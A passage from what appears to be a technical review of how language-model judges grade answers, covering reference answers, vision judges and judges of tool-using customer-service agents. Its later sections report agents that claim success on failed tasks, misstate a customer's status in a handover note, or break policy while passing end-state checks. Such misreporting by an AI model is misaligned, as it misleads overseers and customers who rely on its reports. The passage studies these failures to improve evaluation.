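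The paper concludes that more capable models still have the weakness. Its results for larger models within a family support that. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen lost far less than the ordinary version. A team using a recent reasoning model should probably expect smaller losses than the worst ones reported.

A judge that rejects references it believes are false might rescue some correct answers when the answer key is wrong. But it may also reject correct answers, because the evidence in a deployed system is often unusual. If a contract sets a notice period of 45 days and the judge believes that such contracts normally set 30, it may mark "45 days" wrong even when the reference gives the same figure. The grade would not show whether the judge had overruled a bad reference or a good one.

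### Grading without a reference

Despite these failures, judges usually do worse without a reference. *No Free Labels* (2025) compared judges with financial professionals who had assessed 1,200 responses to business, finance and general questions. Without a reference, the judges agreed closely with the professionals only on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. Giving the judges expert-written references largely fixed this. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with a sample of human judgments.

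Judges are similarly generous with numerical ratings. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated single responses without a reference. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale and varied from run to run, so they did little to separate good responses from mediocre ones.

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. It used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median of some property is across many published devices, and computed the answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Judges then graded them with the computed answer, with the retrieved material (up to eight passages, plus query logs for one system that searched the database), or with only the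 question. The balanced accuracies below are calculated from the study's reported error rates.

| Judge | With the computed answer | With the retrieved material | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The retrieved passages barely helped the strongest judge, because eight passages are not enough to check a median over hundreds of papers. Query logs helped more. Opus accepted 47% of the wrong answers from the system that searched the database when it had no logs, and 26% when it had them, because it noticed errors such as a mean computed instead of a median. With the computed reference answer, it accepted under 1%, because the reference condensed all the records into one number.

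When Opus saw only the question, it accepted 11% of wrong answers and rejected 31% of correct ones, so it was not especially generous overall. The two smaller judges wrongly gave first place to a system that answered from memory and was right 4.2% of the time.

Comparing only the totals can make an inaccurate judge look accurate. When Opus had the retrieved material, it marked 20.8% of answers as correct, almost exactly the true share. But it had rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted 9% of the wrong ones. The errors nearly cancelled because wrong answers were about four times as common as correct ones.

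### Writing references that carry more of the evidence

The reference answer to the second-floor question gave only the price range. The rubric below adds much more information in a few lines. Its line about permit fees is invented.

| Entry | Error it addresses |
|---|---|
| The passages give $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly up to $400 to $500. | A wrong price, or a claim that there is none |
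| Accept a total cost if the reply states a floor area and the arithmetic is right. | Rejecting a correct answer in another form |
| The passages give no permit fees. Flag any figure for them. | Invented detail beside a right answer |
| For other claims about the passages, answer "cannot determine". | Guessing about facts the rubric omits |
| Grade against these figures even if you believe prices have changed. | Overruling the reference |

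The third entry is easy to overlook because reference writers tend to record what the evidence contains, not what is missing from it. The fourth sends some answers to a human reviewer, and the reference writer can use the claims in those answers to decide which facts to add. The last entry may have little effect, because instructions worked poorly for Lee and colleagues.

For numbers, the writer should specify the units and the tolerance. Han and colleagues gave their judges a tolerance with each computed answer. For instance, they accepted a median within 5% but required exact counts. For names and dates, the writer should list every acceptable answer and the date when the list was correct. If the method matters, the writer should give it a separate criterion, and the judge needs to see the working.

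When many outputs are acceptable, a list of facts is safer than a sample answer. For the invented bridge article, the writer would list the approval, the cost and the start date, and note that a summary may omit the start date but must not change it. If the judge can read the article itself, the FRANK result is a reason to leave out the reference summary.

Someone other than the writer should check the reference against the evidence, as WildTrace did with its rubrics. The reference should not come from one of the systems being tested. Once answers arrive, the checker should first look at cases where several strong models agree with one another but disagree with the reference. The models may all have made the same mistake, so the checker has to go back to the evidence before changing anything.

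## Grading answers about images, video and sound

When the evidence is a photograph or a recording, a text-only judge gets only what someone has put into words, whereas a reference answer about a contract can quote the contract itself. A team can give a text-only judge a reference answer or a description of the material. It can also use a judge that takes in images or audio directly, but giving the judge an image does not guarantee that the judge uses it.

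### A reference in place of the image

Guo and colleagues write their rubrics so that a text-only judge can check each criterion against the reference answer, without interpreting the image again. They instruct the judge to side with the reference when an answer disagrees with it, to add no criteria of its own, and to ignore incorrect extra detail unless it contradicts a criterion.

Three judges from different vendors regraded the answers of five systems. They gave the same verdict on 95.2% of the answers and ranked the systems identically. But none of the judges saw the images, and all of them used the same references, so their agreement shows only that comparing an answer with its reference is easy. On a question about horses pulling a plough, GPT-6 Astra answered that the chains hang slack, while the reference answer is that they are taut. All three judges should mark that answer wrong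 even if the reference is mistaken. The protection against bad references was an earlier human review, which cut 3,466 draft questions to 522 in three rounds.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, checked a similar judge more closely. They gave models an image, a question and one sentence of text that was true, false or irrelevant. In one case, the image shows salt going into coffee and the false sentence mentions sugar. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, received the question, the model's answer, the sentence, whether the sentence was true, and a short label for what the image shows ("salt"), but not the image itself.

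Lai and Huang then ran a second version of the judge without the sentence. The two versions agreed on 92.5% of verdicts when the sentence was true or irrelevant, but on only 85.7% when it was false. The false sentence may have swayed the judge that read it, or it may have made the models' answers harder to grade, since some answers mixed what the image showed with what the text said. The agreement figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. Across all conditions, the average scores differed by only 0.8 points, so the disagreements matter more for individual verdicts than for totals.

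One author also reviewed 719 verdicts with the images in view and accepted 718. This is strong evidence that the judge followed the labels, but Gemini 3 Flash wrote the labels and nobody checked them independently. Some look doubtful. For example, one question asks what utensil people typically use to eat soup from a bowl, and the label is "fork" because the image shows a fork. A model that answers "a spoon" has answered the question as worded, but the judge should still mark it wrong, and an auditor who compares the verdict with the label should approve.

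### Right answers from a model that never saw the image

Comparing an answer with a reference doesn't show a judge how the model arrived at it. To find out how often a model could pass without seeing the images and videos, Guo and colleagues removed them and ran GPT-6 Astra again. Its score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. The model often guessed, even though they had told it to say so if it lacked the information to answer.

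Most of the passes came on questions with two possible answers. When asked whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director, the model replied that the director was too far away. The reference answer was also no, so the reply passed. The model attempted each of the 522 questions three times, passing 67 at least once but only 4 every time.

For another question, the model had to say what had created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing and cite visible evidence. Without the image, it named a flash flood and cited exposed roots and uprooted trees. The question's wording had revealed the cause, and the invented evidence happened to match. A criterion that requires visible evidence therefore offers little protection if a plausible guess can satisfy it.

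The low overall score shows that the benchmark as a whole requires the images, but not that a model used the image for any particular answer. Even with the photograph, a correct "no" about the musician can be a guess. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) introduces a Polish benchmark and describes the same test, with the prompt and scoring unchanged. It adds a version that keeps the image and removes the question, since models can sometimes pick the right option from a multiple-choice list alone.

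A team can run this test on its own questions by removing the image, collecting several answers to each question and grading them with the usual judge. If the model repeatedly passes a question without the image, the question needs rewriting so that the answer depends on a detail the model is unlikely to guess. The question about the musician could also ask who is sitting between him and the director.

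### What a description leaves out

One description can serve many questions about the same image, which takes less work than writing a reference for each question. But whoever writes it has to guess which details will matter. For example, one of Guo and colleagues' questions is whether a diver can see the black fish above the tallest coral. "A diver swims past coral among tropical fish" may be an accurate caption, but it leaves out where the black fish is and which way the diver is facing, so a judge can't use it to check the answer. Captions also tend to leave out exact counts and small text.

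Video and sound lose more than images do when they are converted to text. One question in the same benchmark is about a 20-minute film, and the answer is that a woman drops her handkerchief. A summary of the film would probably omit this. Guo and colleagues strip the audio from their clips, so their results don't cover sound, but the same reasoning applies. A transcript of a customer's call leaves out the tone of voice. "Great, thanks a lot" reads the same whether the customer is pleased or sarcastic, so a judge with only the transcript cannot check a summary that says the customer was satisfied.

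Guo and colleagues contrast their questions with those in many academic benchmarks, where the image supplies facts that someone could transcribe, such as the values in a plot, and a sufficiently complete description preserves the task. Their own questions depend on things like depth, line of sight and intention, which are much harder to describe without giving away the answer.

A common way to handle incomplete captions is to make the judge lenient. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a text-only judge, prompted to "be permissive", compares answers with captions and decides whether each answer is broadly about the same image. Leniency suits this narrow question, but the judge would presumably also pass an answer that gets the number of people wrong.

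*Theia* (2026) uses a text-only judge to compare captions of the same image by a small model and a large one. The paper gives two reasons for withholding the image. If the judge saw it, the judge might rely on its own reading of the scene. The captions are also meant to train another model that will never see the images, so only the information in the text matters. Because the judge measures agreement between captions, it will miss errors that both models make, such as mistaking smoke for fog.

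### Do descriptions improve the grades?

An early test gave mixed results. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) had models score answers about images from 1 to 5 and compared the scores with human annotators' scores. On a 10% sample of the data, they either replaced the image with a detailed model-written description or removed it. The table gives the correlation with the human scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement in the pattern of scores and 0 would be none.

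| Judge | No image | Description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.299 | 0.435 |
| Gemini | 0.108 | 0.120 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.223 | 0.154 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.151 | 0.054 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.126 | 0.060 |

All three text-only models judged worse with a description, though these are the judges for which a team would need one. GPT-4V judged better with a description, and its score came fairly close to the 0.490 it reached with images on the full dataset. The paper concludes that descriptions significantly improve judging, but its results for the text-only models don't support this.

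The paper also reports that when judges chose between two answers, with ties excluded, judges given descriptions beat the usual results with images. GPT-4V matched people's choices 87.8% of the time with a description and 77.3% with the image. However, it matched them 86.8% of the time with neither, so the description can account for only one point of the difference, and the rest probably reflects the sample. GPT-4V also returned only 355 verdicts for the 425 pairs when it had no image, so it may have skipped some of the harder pairs. All of these models are now old, and the experiment is better evidence about how to test descriptions than about how well they work today.

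Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, had judges write a caption of the image before judging, with the image still available. Across eight judges and two benchmarks, adding the caption changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +1.5 percentage points. Zou and colleagues attribute the failures to captions that omit details mentioned in the answers. The judge cannot check these details against the caption and tends to accept them.

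### Judges that have the image and neglect it

The same study found that seeing the image did little to help judges predict which of two answers people preferred. Zou and colleagues tested six judges with and without the image on two benchmarks. Adding the image raised accuracy by at most 2.9 points on the first benchmark and 4.0 on the second, and it slightly lowered accuracy for two judges on the first benchmark.

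They explain this by a preference for informative answers, which add explanations, facts or examples to a minimal reply. In one case, the question is about the name of a park, but the name does not appear in the image. One answer is that the name is not visible, and the other is an invented name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model replied that the image did not reveal the name when it was asked the question directly.

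To measure the preference, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide, without the image, which answer in each pair was more informative. They then split the pairs by whether people had preferred that answer. On the first benchmark, *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of pairs when they preferred the more informative answer and on 26.3%, worse than chance, when they preferred the less informative one. The gap was 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 52.9 for Llama 3.2 90B. The gap shrank but remained large when the two answers were about equally long, so the judges were not simply choosing the longer one.

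The small gain from adding the image is weaker evidence that judges neglect it than it seems, because people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of these pairs, and a judge can often pick that answer without the image. The judges did not ignore the image entirely, since it helped more on the remaining pairs and removing it strengthened their preference for informative answers. GPT-4o's own gap may also be inflated, because GPT-4o was also used to label which answers were informative. But this does not easily explain the other judges' gaps, and the 26.3% remains the most worrying figure.

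The judge had the image and could apparently read it, but its verdict did not depend enough on what it read. This failure therefore differs from both an evidence gap and an ordinary ability gap. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested 26 models as judges on more than 1,800 samples and also reports that judges systematically neglected part of the input.

One way to test whether a judge uses an image is to edit the image so that the right verdict flips, then see whether the judge's verdict changes too. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) points out that a judge can fail this test because it ignored the image or because it could not perceive the edit. To tell which happened when an edit changes a 3 to an 8 in small print, the team should also ask the judge what the number is. If the judge reads the 8 correctly but keeps its old verdict, it needs a better procedure. If it still reads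 a 3, it may need a larger crop or a stronger model.

### How many planted errors vision judges miss

Newer and stronger judges still miss many errors. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) generated good answers to questions about images, then made copies of the answers with one kind of error in each. For example, they changed a dalmatian to a labrador, or a 15% increase to 12%. They did the same with generated images, and human reviewers kept only the errors that should lower a grade. The full set has over 4,000 cases. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, each at its highest reasoning setting.

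In the worst conditions, the judges missed more than half of the planted errors. They did notably worse on generated images than on written answers, so this figure is not a good estimate of the usual miss rate for answers about a photograph. The judges had particular trouble with small visual details and spatial relations. More reasoning did not consistently help.

Judges' performance depended a good deal on how they were asked to grade. They did worst when they scored one answer at a time and best when they saw the correct and faulty answers side by side. A pair shows the judge where the answers differ and so, presumably, where to look in the image. But a deployed system usually produces only one answer, so side-by-side comparison is often impossible. The scoring results also partly reflect how judges turn findings into numbers, because an error counted as missed if the score did not change.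 Some judges described the error in their explanation but gave the same score anyway. A team that reads only the score would miss these correct observations. Asking judges to list errors before scoring would preserve them, even if the score stayed the same.

Video adds a more basic problem because many models receive sampled frames rather than the whole clip. When Guo and colleagues varied the number of frames, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on their video questions rose from 33.8% with 10 frames to 51.7% with 500. The median clip lasts 76 seconds, so 10 frames leave gaps of about eight seconds. Even a very capable judge given only those frames cannot see something that happens between two of them, such as a handkerchief falling.

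Tools for cropping and zooming help with some of this. With them, Claude Opus 5 answered 51.3% of a subset of the questions correctly, up from 30.8% without them, but used 12 to 14 times as many reasoning tokens. The tools can also mislead the model. In one question, it had to say where a hanging light bulb would land relative to a man if it fell. Without tools, the model correctly said behind him. With tools, it drew a vertical line through the bulb, measured pixel positions, and concluded that the bulb would hit his head. Its measurements were precise, but a flat image gives no direct measure of depth. These results come from answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge that inspects an image would face the same limits.

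If an answer can be correct without agreeing with the image, the judge should not be given the image. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) compared thirteen vision judges with text alone, with text and a matching image, and with text and a misleading image. It concludes that irrelevant images make verdicts less stable without adding useful information.

### Making the judge check each detail

Zou and colleagues' correction forces the judge to compare the answers with the image before choosing between them. It works in three steps:

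1. The judge edits each answer to agree with the image. If an answer mentions a "Boeing 747" and the image shows only that it is a commercial airliner, the judge writes that and notes that it cannot confirm the model.
2. It merges the edited answers into one text that keeps every supported detail from both.
3. It compares the original answers with this text and picks the better one.

RevisEval, the method in the previous section that adapts the reference to each response, has a similar design. Here, however, the reviser has the evidence, so it can distinguish supported details from invented ones. The merged text also keeps true details that an ordinary reference summary would omit.

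The table shows the effect on GPT-4o's agreement with people on *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. In the simpler method in the middle row, the judge answers the question itself and uses that answer as the reference.

| Method | All pairs | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Judge's own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
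| Edited and merged answers | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

The judge's own answer helped it reject false details but also led it to reject true ones that its answer had omitted. The merged text improved its judgments of both kinds of detail. Across eight judges and two benchmarks, the method raised accuracy by up to 9.84 points. Judges that read images well gained the most, while weaker judges gained less because they made more mistakes while editing.

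The first two steps happen in one call, so the method needs only one extra call. In a timing test, the method raised the average time per case from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds. GPT-4o still chose wrongly on more than half of the pairs in the last column. Sometimes the judge left a false claim in the merged text, and sometimes it wrote an accurate text but still preferred the more informative answer.

*MJ1* (2026) has the judge describe the images first, then extract the claims in each answer and check them against its description. The paper argues that a judge pays less attention to the image as it writes more text, so it should record what it sees early. Captions alone barely helped in Zou and colleagues' experiments, so the claim-by-claim check is probably more important than the description.

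A judge may also describe an image, video or sound more accurately if it does so before reading the answers. Lai and Huang found a similar effect in models answering questions. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% when an unusual image came with a false sentence, but 84.2% when one call described the image without the sentence and a second call combined the two. The same procedure lowered Qwen3-Instruct's score from 77.8% to 68.0%, however, and all these scores rest on the unchecked labels. A team should try both orders with its own judge.

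### Choosing a judge for a chart question

Suppose a bar chart shows monthly ferry passengers from January to June, with 58,000 in April, 70,000 in May and 64,000 in June. The question asks which month had the most passengers, and how many more it had than April. The reference answer is "May, about 12,000 more". The description of the chart is "A bar chart of monthly ferry passengers from January to June. Numbers rise to a peak of about 70,000 in May and then fall." The table shows whether each judge can catch the problem with a reply.

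| Reply | Judge with the reference | Judge with the description | Judge with the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| "June, by about 6,000." | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it compares the bars correctly |
| "May, by about 20,000." | Yes | No | Yes, if it reads April's bar correctly |
| "May, by about 12,000. June fell to 50,000." | No | No | Yes, if it checks the claim about June |
| "May, by about 12,000", as a lucky guess | No | No | No |

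The description doesn't include enough detail to answer a question about April. A judge that relies on it cannot tell whether a stated difference is correct, so it must accept every figure or reject some correct ones. The reference answer covers the question asked, but if its writer misread April's bar as 48,000, a judge using it will reject every correct reply. A judge that has the chart could avoid that mistake, as long as it isn't also given the bad reference.

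For this question, the team should look for the numbers behind the chart before paying for a vision judge. A text-only judge with the six monthly values and the reference can catch the first three faulty replies, and a program can check the reference against the same values. The values do not describe the chart's appearance, so if a reply warns that the vertical axis starts at 50,000, only someone who sees the chart can check this. The team could send such claims to a vision judge, one at a time.

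If the numbers are unavailable, the reply's answer to the question should be graded against the reference, and a vision judge should check any other claims. Vision judges miss many errors, so a person should review a sample of the replies they pass as well as their objections. These checks don't detect lucky guesses. A model guessing among the chart's six months would name the right one about one time in six, but it would rarely also guess the difference from April.

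## Grading agents that use tools

An agent gathers more evidence as it works, unlike a model answering questions about a fixed chart. Each tool call returns a result, and some calls also change records outside the conversation. A team therefore has to decide how much of the run to show the judge, and whether to include the records as they stand after the run.

### Four views of a refund

Suppose an agent must confirm that a customer is eligible before it pays a refund. The table adds the end state to the three views compared earlier. For each view, it gives an invented example of a faulty refund that a judge with that view cannot detect.

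| View | What the judge receives | A faulty refund that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Final reply | The request and the agent's last message | The agent never ran the eligibility check. |
| List of calls | The same, plus each tool call and its arguments | The check came back negative and the agent paid anyway. |
| Full trajectory | The same, plus the result of each call | The agent ran the check and the customer was eligible, but the first payment call timed out. The agent tried again, and both payments went through, but only the second returned a confirmation. |
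| End state | The customer's and the shop's records after the run | The agent never ran the check, but the customer was eligible and got the right amount. |

A judge cannot work out the trajectory from the end state, since the records look the same after a proper refund and after one that was correct only by luck. The judge needs both the trajectory and the end state to catch the double payment and the skipped check.

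*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects both for 300 agent tasks, along with logs from the services the agent calls, all recorded outside the agent's view. An ordinary LLM judge missed 44% of the safety violations that the full grading system found, and 13% of the cases where an agent failed to recover from a tool error. The full system also applies fixed rules about forbidden actions, so a lack of evidence may not explain the whole difference.

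### Planted faults at the support desk

Mohammadi's simulated refund desge gives a cleaner measurement. It has seven tools and a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility, refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate to a person, and claim nothing in the reply that the records don't support. A script that always follows the procedure produced 100 clean runs. A program then planted faults and replayed the calls, so the tool results were genuine. It made 50 runs for each of six faults, for a total of 400 runs including the clean ones. The refund tool pays without checking eligibility, as a real payment service would, so only the procedure requires an agent to check.

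Each faulty run is paired with the clean run it came from. Paired discrimination is the share of faulty runs the judge flags minus the share of paired clean runs it flags. A judge scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and no clean ones, and 0 if the fault doesn't affect its verdicts.

Mohammadi tested Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, in two judging roles. The reply-only judge saw the request and the final reply. The step judge saw the full trajectory and had instructions to check each step.

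| Planted fault | Reply-only: recall | Reply-only: paired discrimination | Step judge: recall | Step judge: paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of reading the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Asked for the policy on an invented product | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunded without the eligibility check | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunded more than the authorised amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
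| Stopped before resolving the request | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

For early stops, the reply-only judge flagged all 50 faulty runs but also 17 of their 50 clean twins, so its paired discrimination was (50 − 17) / 50 = 0.66.

The faulty lookups and refunds left the reply unchanged, so by the identical-views argument the reply-only judge could not tell a faulty run from its clean twin. Its recall of up to 76% came from a tendency to flag refunds whether or not the run was faulty. Among the clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds and 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee. It flagged none of the 50 in which the agent correctly escalated a request that was too late, concerned a non-refundable item or came from the wrong customer.

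Mohammadi could plant skipped checks and excessive refunds only in cases where the agent was supposed to pay, so these faults had the highest recall. The recall figures make the judge look better at spotting skipped checks than faulty lookups, although it could spot neither.

Subtracting the overall false alarm rate from recall corrects only part of this. The reply-only judge had a recall of 61% and a false alarm rate of 33%, a difference of 0.28, but its overall paired discrimination was 0.16. Refunds made up a larger share of the faulty runs than of the clean runs, and the judge flagged refunds more often whether or not they were faulty.

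Grouping the faults by their consequences is also misleading, because it makes the reply-only judge seem to catch the faults that matter most. The judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation and 45% of the others, but paired discrimination was only 0.39 for the first group and 0.05 for the second. All of that discrimination came from early stops and invented promises, which change the reply.

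Recall was unstable too. When Mohammadi reran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model, the reply-only judge's recall on the hidden faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination stayed at zero.

### What the step judge overlooked

The step judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but with a sample of that size, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, nearly half of the judge's flags would be wrong.

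The judge also caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises. In one run, the agent's reply ended by claiming it had cancelled a subscription, although no tool result mentioned one. The judge approved all six steps and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Eight of the nine promises it caught used the same sentence, which offered a €10 voucher. It flagged only one of the 42 runs that contained the other three promises. In at least 11 of the misses, the judge's explanation mentioned the invented promise and accepted it, so the judge was not simply skipping the reply.

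Taking the majority of three votes raised the time per run from 10 to 30 seconds and caught no more of the promises. A separate pass that looks for a tool result that supports each claim in the reply might work better, but Mohammadi did not test one.

For comparison, an ordinary program with eight rules flagged every early stop, skipped check, excessive refund and invented product, and it flagged no clean runs. It missed the repeated order lookups, which broke none of its rules, and the invented promises, because it could not read the reply. A ninth rule that required the script's exact order of calls caught all the repeated lookups, but it rejected 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that had passed the other rules, mostly because that agent had escalated more than once. A team can use a program to check rules that it can state exactly, such as "no refund without a passing check", and use the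 judge to assess steps that may acceptably vary.

### Evidence or instructions?

The two judges had different instructions and saw different information, so either difference could explain the gap between them. Mohammadi therefore ran a follow-up with all four combinations of instructions and information, after publishing predictions of the results.

| Judge sees | Judge's task | False alarm rate | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed |
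|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The false alarm rates cover 141 clean runs, 41 more than in the first test.

When the judge couldn't see the agent's steps, no instruction made up for their absence. When it could see them, it caught every refund that skipped the check or had the wrong amount, even when it was asked to judge only the reply. Telling the judge to check each step helped it catch subtler faults. Without that instruction, it flagged only 32 of the 50 requests about invented products and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. Neither the steps nor the instruction clearly helped it detect invented promises, where paired discrimination ranged from 0.14 to 0.26.

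### From planted faults to an agent's own

These results come from one simulated desk, short runs and small models. The zeros apply to any judge that sees only the request and the reply, but a stronger model might well catch more of the invented promises.

Planted faults may also differ from the ones agents make. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B run the desk itself for 60 episodes, and the rule program found faults in 13, all early stops. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs and 18 of the other 47, while the step judge flagged 6 of the faulty runs and 4 of the others. The seven faulty runs that the step judge passed all ended with a reply that read as if the request had been resolved. The planted early stops were much easier to spot because they ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the request.

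The numbers are too small to show which judge is better, and the same model was both agent and judge. Still, the step judge did worse here than its 96% recall on planted early stops suggested.

### Agents that falsely claim success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied runs in which an agent reports success but the final records show that it failed. One of its sources was tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with an automatic check of the final database, where agents claimed success in 616 of 1,730 failed runs (36%). The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result. By model, it ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

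Advani tested five judges on about 200 runs, split roughly evenly between false and real successes. The scores below are AUROC values, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
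| Full trajectory | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| Trajectory without the closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Trajectory without any of the agent's prose | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Full trajectory and a checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Full trajectory, to review turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Full trajectory and the task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | not tested | not tested |

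Removing the agent's closing message raised the scores of four judges, which fits Advani's explanation that confident language misleads them. But the gains were small, and removing all of the agent's prose helped only three judges.

Surprisingly, these judges did much worse than Mohammadi's small step judge. One likely reason is that the step judge had the desk's written procedure, while most of Advani's prompts include no airline or shop rules. If an agent grants a refund that the airline forbids and truthfully reports it, the run counts as a false success because it fails the database check and ends in a claim of success. A judge without the airline's rules can't tell that the refund was forbidden. Missing rules don't explain the low scores of judges given the task specification, which lists the expected actions. Those judges apparently had much of the evidence they needed and failed to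 use it.

Advani also tested judges on AppWorld, where coding agents operate simulated personal apps, and reports a best score of 0.54 for judging from the sequence of calls. This score is weak evidence of how good the judges are. They had to say whether the agent had completed its task, but the test compared false successes with failures that the agent had admitted. The right answer was "no" for both groups, so even a perfect judge could score 0.5.

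A simple classifier trained on the words in tau2-bench runs did better than the judges, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. Advani reports that it found 72% of false successes when it flagged 10% of runs, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. Flagging 10% of the judge's runs could find at most about 22% of its false successes, so the AUROC comparison is fairer. The classifier needs examples from the domain where it will be used. Its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

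### Correct outcomes reached the wrong way

Checking the final records exposes false successes, but it passes agents that break the rules and still leave the right records. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases among successful runs on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. Their judge, GPT-5, received the operator's policy, the expected result and the whole transcript. It made four main comparisons:

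- what the tools returned with what the agent told the customer
- the policy with what the agent said about it
- the policy with what the agent did
- the actions that the agent claimed with the calls it made

The judge also checked whether the agent had respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. It found at least one violation in 27% to 78% of successful runs, depending on the model and the domain. On retail tasks, excluding these runs cut GPT-5's success rate from 79% to 58%, Kimi K2 Thinking's from 61% to 27% and Mistral Large 3's from 68% to 16%, which moved Mistral from above Kimi to below it.

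In one run, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but described her as a Gold member in its handover note to a human colleague. The run passed because the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. The colleague could easily have relied on the note and given her compensation she was not due.

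Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 successful airline runs that the judge had flagged and confirmed violations in 124. This suggests that most flags were right, but the review does not show how many violations the judge missed. The percentages also give every violation equal weight, whether the agent misstated a baggage allowance or made a forbidden cancellation.

The end-state check can also be wrong. In one task, the agent was supposed to refuse a cancellation and a date change, and leave the database untouched. The agent refused both, then offered a new booking, which the policy allowed. The customer accepted, but the simulation ended before the agent could make the booking, and the run passed. If the agent had made the booking, the database would have changed and the run would have failed. As with a reference answer, the author of an expected end state may not have thought of every acceptable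 outcome.

### Judges that inspect the environment

When the result is a slide deck or a folder of files, a single expected end state is hard to write down, and the log may not show what the result looks like. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could inspect the result themselves. The benchmark's 516 labelled runs cover web research, files, databases and office documents. For files, databases and documents, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the end state, then gave the judge tools to explore it. For web research, the judge could browse the sources.

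Giving judges tools to inspect the environment raised the average F1 score from 0.59 to 0.72 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.64 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3 Pro, a more expensive model and the best judge without tools, scored 0.75.

The error rates show where the gain came from. These are for DeepSeek-V3.2, with recall as the share of failed runs that it flagged.

| Task | Recall, no tools | Recall, tools | False alarm rate, no tools | False alarm rate, tools |
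|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 50% | 51% | 30% | 9% |
| Databases | 30% | 43% | 11% | 6% |
| Slides | 89% | 89% | 54% | 21% |
| Spreadsheets | 67% | 81% | 28% | 21% |

On files and slides, almost all the gain came from fewer false alarms. Tools let the judge confirm good work it had previously rejected, but it still passed about half of the failed file runs.

Shi and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to judges that misread what the tools returned or drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder. The judge compared the files and found that the agent had left one copy of each behind. It noted that a strict reading required moving every copy, but accepted the agent's version as defensible. More access would not have helped, because the judge already had the evidence it needed.

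Tools can also make a judge worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score on file tasks fell from 0.70 to 0.63 when it had them.

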